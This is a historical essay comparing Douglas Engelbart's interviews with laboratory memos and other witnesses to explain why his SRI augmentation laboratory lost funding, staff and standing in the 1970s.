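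Engelbart couldn't at first remember Rosenblatt's name, and said he should have because "I've just had so much empathy for him over the years." He did not explain why. Rosenblatt's approach had been very popular, but it fell out of favour after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on its limits in 1969. Engelbart may have seen a similarity to his own laboratory, which lost its backing a few years later.

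Lowood then asked about ARPA's reputation for funding research at the frontier, including AI. Engelbart agreed that the agency deserved it. He said that time sharing would have taken much longer without ARPA and that computer networks were obviously its doing. He was more guarded about AI, which ARPA had "carried" for many years and which "still has to prove itself in the world", but he immediately added that he was not commenting on whether it would. He thought it too much to ask that everything ARPA funded should pan out. This was generous, given that in 2005 he would complain that reviewers had preferred AI or microcomputers to his own work.

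### The disaster he feared

The "global disaster" Engelbart spoke of in 1994 would come from people's failure to cope with their problems. He had described the same danger to Lowood and Adams in 1986, and he repeated it to Landau and Clegg when he explained why he had wanted a pointing device. He did not warn in the 1986, January 1987 or 1994 interviews that intelligent machines might escape human control.

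Minsky, himself an AI researcher, had told Darrach in 1970 that "man's limited mind" might not be able to control such powerful machines. Engelbart had met a related fear about his own ideas at Berkeley in the 1950s. When he talked about using computers to help people reason, his acquaintances in the liberal arts reacted as if he were trying to "rupture something" in the way human beings ought to think.

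Engelbart's silence on whether intelligent machines could be dangerous is weak evidence of what he believed, because nobody asked him about it. Lowood asked about AI as an episode in the history of SRI and ARPA, and Eklund did not ask about AI at all. Engelbart also kept speaking in public for years after these interviews. The Doug Engelbart Institute lists a keynote he gave at Stanford in November 2004, at a conference called Accelerating Change, and a 2007 interview on collective IQ and human augmentation. The three earlier transcripts cannot rule out that he raised the subject on such occasions.

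## Why his program lost support: his account, other witnesses and laboratory records

Engelbart complained that his managers, his sponsors and much of the computing profession never understood what he was trying to do. He dated the trouble from 1963, when ARPA first gave him money. He blamed SRI, sponsors who liked only parts of his system and, later, a fashion for computers that anyone could use immediately. He admitted to being a poor manager, though he was speaking of his earlier company. He did not tell Eklund in 1994 about the quarrels inside his laboratory, which are known from its papers and from people who worked there.

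### The first ARPA contract

Engelbart had little money before 1963. The Air Force grant covered about half the cost of his work and none of SRI's overhead. He told the Smithsonian Institution that a committee from the National Institutes of Mental Health had visited and found his proposal interesting, but turned it down because it needed sophisticated programming, which Palo Alto didn't have.

ARPA's contract was worth a couple of hundred thousand dollars. In his January 1987 interview for Stanford University, Engelbart said that Roy Amara, his manager at SRI, told him another man would lead the ARPA project and hire its staff. Engelbart would get a new title and write proposals. He could talk to the people doing the work only when Amara was in the room, and Amara scolded him after meetings for pushing people around. A former SRI employee later found an old memo about one of Engelbart's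 proposals. Somebody had written on the back that "we shouldn't let this guy out of the Institute".

The new leader, John Wensley, had come from England with a lot of programming experience. He and Engelbart disagreed over how people should give commands. To delete a word, Wensley's users had to type "DELETE WORD" in full, but Engelbart wanted them to type D and W. Wensley said people had tried abbreviations and they didn't work. Engelbart answered that those people had been working without feedback. On an interactive screen, users could see at once what a command had done.

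The project dismayed Licklider. A man telephoned Engelbart at home and said his own boss might fire him for funding such work. The transcript does not name the caller, but from that remark he was evidently Licklider. For the next year he offered only enough money for Engelbart and one or two others, and SRI told Engelbart to buy his computer out of that. Then Robert Taylor called from NASA. He had offered NASA's Langley Research Center money for computer work it wanted to do, on condition that an extra $80,000 went to Engelbart. Together with Licklider's money, that was enough for Engelbart to start again.

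Licklider remembered being more generous. In Aspray and Norberg's *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988), he said that Engelbart had been "working on a shoestring, and we funded him pretty well". He did not mention Wensley or the cut. But he also said that a laboratory needed at least about $300,000 to accomplish anything, because it had to have a computer and people to run it. By that standard, even Engelbart's first contract was too small. Taylor's part in the rescue is less disputed. McJones also places Taylor's early funding of Engelbart at NASA in *Oral history of Robert W. Taylor*, a summary of an interview he recorded in 2008.

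The story of Wensley and Amara comes from Engelbart alone. He told Eklund much the same story seven years later, and he acknowledged that Wensley was a persuasive talker who knew computers. Amara may have had good reason to want an experienced programmer in charge of SRI's first contract with an important new sponsor.

Licklider's interview also helps explain a lasting difference between Engelbart and ARPA. Licklider spread his money over many laboratories to get "a supply of parts and methods and techniques" that different people would use to build different systems. He regarded the number of buttons on the mouse as a trivial question that a psychologist could settle by experiment. Engelbart wanted to develop one system in which tools and ways of working changed together. He complained in 1994 that his sponsors had come to appreciate only parts of his work, which were what Licklider had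 set out to fund.

### The year after the demonstration

The Doug Engelbart Institute reports that the 1968 demonstration drew an audience of about 2,000 and received a standing ovation. Engelbart expected many people to take up the work over the next year. Instead, visitors came to the laboratory, said "Wow" and went home. He compared them to people who watch researchers strap on devices and float around a room, and find it very interesting but don't connect it with their own future.

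Engelbart attributed this to a failure of imagination, but the system was also less finished than it looked. Landau and Clegg quote Bill English as saying that the demonstration's video conferencing, multiple windows and networking were simulated. Engelbart's student David Evans wrote in his 1969 thesis that NLS was still only a "highly developed monologue support system". Visitors who wanted the collaborative features for their own organisations could not simply have installed them.

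### A library or an experiment

Engelbart hoped to find his collaborators on the ARPANET. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) is the best account of what happened. It is based largely on the Journal, a part of NLS where staff permanently filed memos and other documents under catalogue numbers. Staff filed more than 30,000 items in five years. The memos are better evidence than interviews of what people thought at the time, because their writers did not know how things would turn out.

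When Taylor first described the network to him in 1966, Engelbart wondered why anyone would want it, but he soon saw how it could serve his own plans. In April 1967, at a meeting of ARPA's contractors in Ann Arbor, he volunteered his laboratory to run the Network Information Center. His staff were not pleased when he told them.

Most of the network's users wanted the centre to be a library that would collect documents about the network, keep them up to date and answer questions by telephone. Engelbart planned to do all this, but he also wanted the users to write and discuss their work through NLS, as his own staff did. This was the next step in bootstrapping, which would extend the group of users to computer specialists across the country. When he asked the other contractors what they wanted, some saw little need for the centre, while others thought it should lead the development of the network's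 conventions.

The centre went online in late 1971, and by January 1972 it had a poor reputation. Richard Watson, a staff member, wrote in a memo that people at a network meeting in Illinois regarded the laboratory and the centre as "somewhat of a joke". Acquaintances kept asking him why he had gone to work there. NLS had its own electronic mail, linked to the Journal, but network users had simpler mail programs and never adopted it.

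In October 1973 Watson blamed what had gone wrong partly on ARPA, saying it gave almost no guidance about what it wanted and did not even tell the centre when new sites joined the network. He also blamed the laboratory. Because the centre had to use NLS, its staff tended to see users' needs in terms of what NLS could do, and sometimes misunderstood them. The software also kept changing to suit the research, which made it hard to offer a stable service.

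Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the centre, answered him the same day. She wrote that her staff were a "foster child" within the laboratory and that colleagues called them "system hogs" for using so much of the computer. She wanted the laboratory to treat the centre as worthwhile research in its own right.

Watson wrote in his memo that the laboratory had failed to understand its users. The memo is the strongest evidence against Engelbart's version of events, because Watson supported the laboratory's aims and had helped to run it.

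### The compulsory groups of 1972

On 25 January 1972, while outsiders were losing patience, Engelbart began an experiment on his own staff. He divided everyone in the laboratory into four discussion groups, which he called PODs, mixing people by age, sex, training, length of service and kind of work. Each group met for at least two hours a week, and attendance was compulsory. The experiment followed from his belief that ways of working had to develop along with tools. He had also been to encounter groups and felt that they had helped him.

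The groups talked about raising children and philosophies of life, and then about Engelbart. Members of one group complained that he "goes off in a corner and hatches ideas" and then surprised everybody with them. Several people felt that the laboratory was doing more service work and less research. Some groups thought the experiment was a success, but others wanted to stop. Walter Bass, who chaired the committee in charge of the groups, wrote in July that "we don't know what the hell is going on".

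One group brought in a consultant, Gus Matzorkis. His report entered the Journal on 11 September and marked the end of the experiment. In it, he described a clash of values among the staff and a habit of brooding over past decisions. He also found that the relationship between the leader and everyone else dominated the laboratory more than it did most workplaces.

Some of the staff had meanwhile turned to Erhard Seminars Training, or EST, a commercial self-improvement course. Engelbart offered to pay half the fee for anyone who wanted to go, and he later sat on its board for a time. The Journal has no entries about what happened next, so Bardini and Friedewald rely on a thinly disguised account by Jacques Vallée, in which converts pressured colleagues who had stayed away. Vallée later stood by his story. But Bardini and Friedewald interpret it through a theory of how crowds choose scapegoats,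 with Engelbart as a prophet who becomes a victim. This is a much less secure basis for explaining the laboratory's decline than the dated memos.

Donald Wallace, one of the programmers, offered another theory in a November 1973 memo called "Of Mice and Man". He proposed that Engelbart was deliberately using fuzzy goals and "inept or indecisive management" to keep his staff confused and so raise the chance of a breakthrough. Bardini and Friedewald take this as a renewal of faith in Engelbart's purpose. The memo reads at least partly as satire, but either way Wallace expected his colleagues to recognise the management he described.

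Engelbart came closest to admitting this weakness in 1987, when he said he had realised he was "not very effective as a manager". But he was talking about Digital Techniques in 1957 and did not apply the remark to his laboratory. The Computer History Museum describes him as brilliant at inspiring excellent engineers to come and work with him, but many of them later left.

### The departures to Xerox PARC

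Engelbart told Eklund that a few of his people went to Xerox PARC when it opened, and that the "real mass exodus" came in 1976, after SRI had replaced him. Within weeks, he said, people were "trotting down the street" to PARC, which ended up with about fourteen of them. In *Enabling technology*, a 2000 lecture at Stanford, he added that more than twenty others had no offer from PARC.

Bardini and Friedewald date the important staff losses to 1970 and 1971, when Bill English and Jeff Rulifson, who had been central to building NLS, left along with others. The laboratory's technical contribution to the ARPANET fell sharply in 1972 and recovered only after new people arrived from other universities.

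Both accounts can be true, since Engelbart was describing how many people left, while Bardini and Friedewald were looking at which people left. But the dates matter, because Engelbart's emphasis makes the exodus a result of his removal. If he had already lost his chief engineer and one of his main programmers by 1971, the laboratory was in trouble five years before SRI replaced him. The early departures also came before the compulsory groups, so the groups cannot have caused them.

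The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that many scientists left in frustration because Engelbart was reluctant to make the technology adapt to people. PARC was also attractive because Xerox was paying for a new laboratory and Taylor, who had joined it early, knew researchers all over the country.

Engelbart felt that PARC had taken the mouse and rejected the rest. In PARC's first months, before it had its own computers, some of its researchers came over to use NLS. Former staff later told him that people at PARC had "an explicit antipathy" to NLS. When he visited, his hosts showed him their electronic mail as if it were new, though it did less than his own had done since 1970.

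Four of Engelbart's former staff led parts of the work on the Star, the networked office computer that followed the Alto. Engelbart once telephoned another former staff member, who had written PARC's method for letting a program on one computer run a procedure on another, and asked how much of it his own laboratory had already had. The man told him that PARC's published method was only a subset of what they had built in Engelbart's laboratory. Engelbart told Eklund that he had not felt welcome at PARC, "whether it's my own problem or what".

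### From SRI to "Siberia"

Bardini and Friedewald write that ARPA stopped funding the laboratory in 1974. In *Toward Integrated, Evolutionary Office Automation Systems* (1978), a paper for an engineering management conference, Engelbart wrote that ARPA had supported him continuously for twelve years from 1963, which would mean until about 1975. By either date, he had lost his main sponsor before he lost his job. He told Eklund that the sponsor had begun to withdraw because it thought the program was going in the wrong direction.

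In the autumn of 1976, SRI told Engelbart it was replacing him as director to get the laboratory "going in the right direction". His house had burned down about six weeks earlier, and he did not finish rebuilding it until 1993. Invisible Revolution's career summary, *Practical Start*, lists him as director until 1977, but it gives only years, and the end date may be when he left SRI.

Engelbart said SRI was ready to close the laboratory until he and his colleagues persuaded it to auction NLS. Tymshare won with a bid he called "a steal" and offered to take any staff who wanted to come. He went, but Tymshare's managers, who had heard from SRI that he was "off the beam", would not let him talk to customers. They told him that customers who got involved would ask for changes, which cost money. This ordinary commercial worry conflicted with Engelbart's method, which depended on learning from users.

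McDonnell Douglas treated him better at first. He could talk to its aircraft engineers as a colleague instead of a salesman. But for about four years he was officially attached to a small office in St Louis, under a man he never met, and got no salary increases. A corporate vice-president promised to listen if Engelbart could win over a team studying a very high-altitude aircraft. A year later the team was using the system enthusiastically to manage its project. After asking around and finding that IBM, DEC and Hewlett-Packard knew nothing about "this link stuff", the vice-president decided that the company should not be in that business.

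The Almanac (2001), a local newspaper, reported that McDonnell Douglas shut down the program in 1989. In 1994, Engelbart said of the years since his removal that it was as though he had been "in Siberia". He said he no longer belonged to any organisation and had no channel for research funding. This seems a fair description of his standing among researchers, but people had been using his system. He said in 2000 that about twenty mainframe computers around the country had been running it for customers, including five at an Air Force site in Illinois.

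### The argument about tricycles

Critics said NLS was too hard to learn. Users had to know a large set of commands, and the fastest users also used the keyset, five keys that the left hand pressed in chords. The Los Angeles Times said that typing acceptably fast on the keyset took a few months of practice. Engelbart said that people had rejected the keyset "out of hand" in 1968, and that other researchers had switched to menus and told him his system was too complex.

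Engelbart's reply about tricycles is sound. A bicycle is harder to ride than a tricycle but much more useful, and people willingly spend time learning to ride one. If designers reject every tool that takes practice, they will never find out what people could do once they had learned to use one. He also argued that nobody in 1910 would have believed how much ordinary people would learn in order to drive.

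But a child learning to ride a bicycle has seen other people enjoy theirs, and can get the full benefit even if nobody else learns. Much of the value of NLS came from sharing it, so newcomers had to trust that it would be useful and hope that their colleagues would learn it too. ARPANET users declined to make that effort when a simpler mail program met their needs. The aircraft team and the Air Force did make it, which suggests that people would learn the system when their work depended on managing complicated documents together. Engelbart's reply to Eklund shows that something difficult can be worth learning, but he gave no figures for how long people took to learn NLS or how much they gained, so the reply doesn't establish that NLS was worth the effort.

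### Microcomputers and artificial intelligence

In 2005 Engelbart gave another explanation in Silicon Valley Watcher's *Exclusive interview with seminal 1960s computer visionary Doug Engelbart*: other research groups had thought his work "could be done better with microcomputers or through machine-based artificial intelligence". According to the article, unfavourable peer review had cost him all his SRI funding by 1979. He cannot have lost his laboratory that late, since SRI had sold NLS two years earlier and he was working for Tymshare.

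There is good evidence for the first half of the charge if "microcomputers" means personal computers in general. PARC built its machines for individuals, while NLS ran on a large computer that many people shared, and PARC hired Engelbart's staff. The word itself fits less well, because the first successful microcomputer kits went on sale in 1975, too late to have influenced ARPA if it had already decided to stop. He may have been using a later word for what PARC was doing, or remembering a later review.

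The evidence that AI researchers caused Engelbart to lose his funding is much weaker. Newell's group had seen no need for his project around 1960, but that was before ARPA gave him any money. Licklider recalled in 1988 that Minsky and McCarthy saw interactive computing mainly as a convenient way to write AI programs. He also counted them among the people who shared his enthusiasm for interactive computing, and he funded research in both fields. When Engelbart explained to Eklund in 1994 why he had lost his laboratory, he did not mention AI.

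Bardini and Friedewald do not name rivalry from AI researchers as a cause either. The memos they quote come from inside the laboratory and contain complaints about ARPA's silence, the needs of network users and Engelbart's leadership. But the laboratory's staff would not necessarily have seen what reviewers wrote about it. SRI's AI group and Engelbart's laboratory both depended on ARPA, so a reviewer could well have compared them. For now, the claim that a reviewer did so and preferred AI rests on Engelbart's account from about thirty years later.
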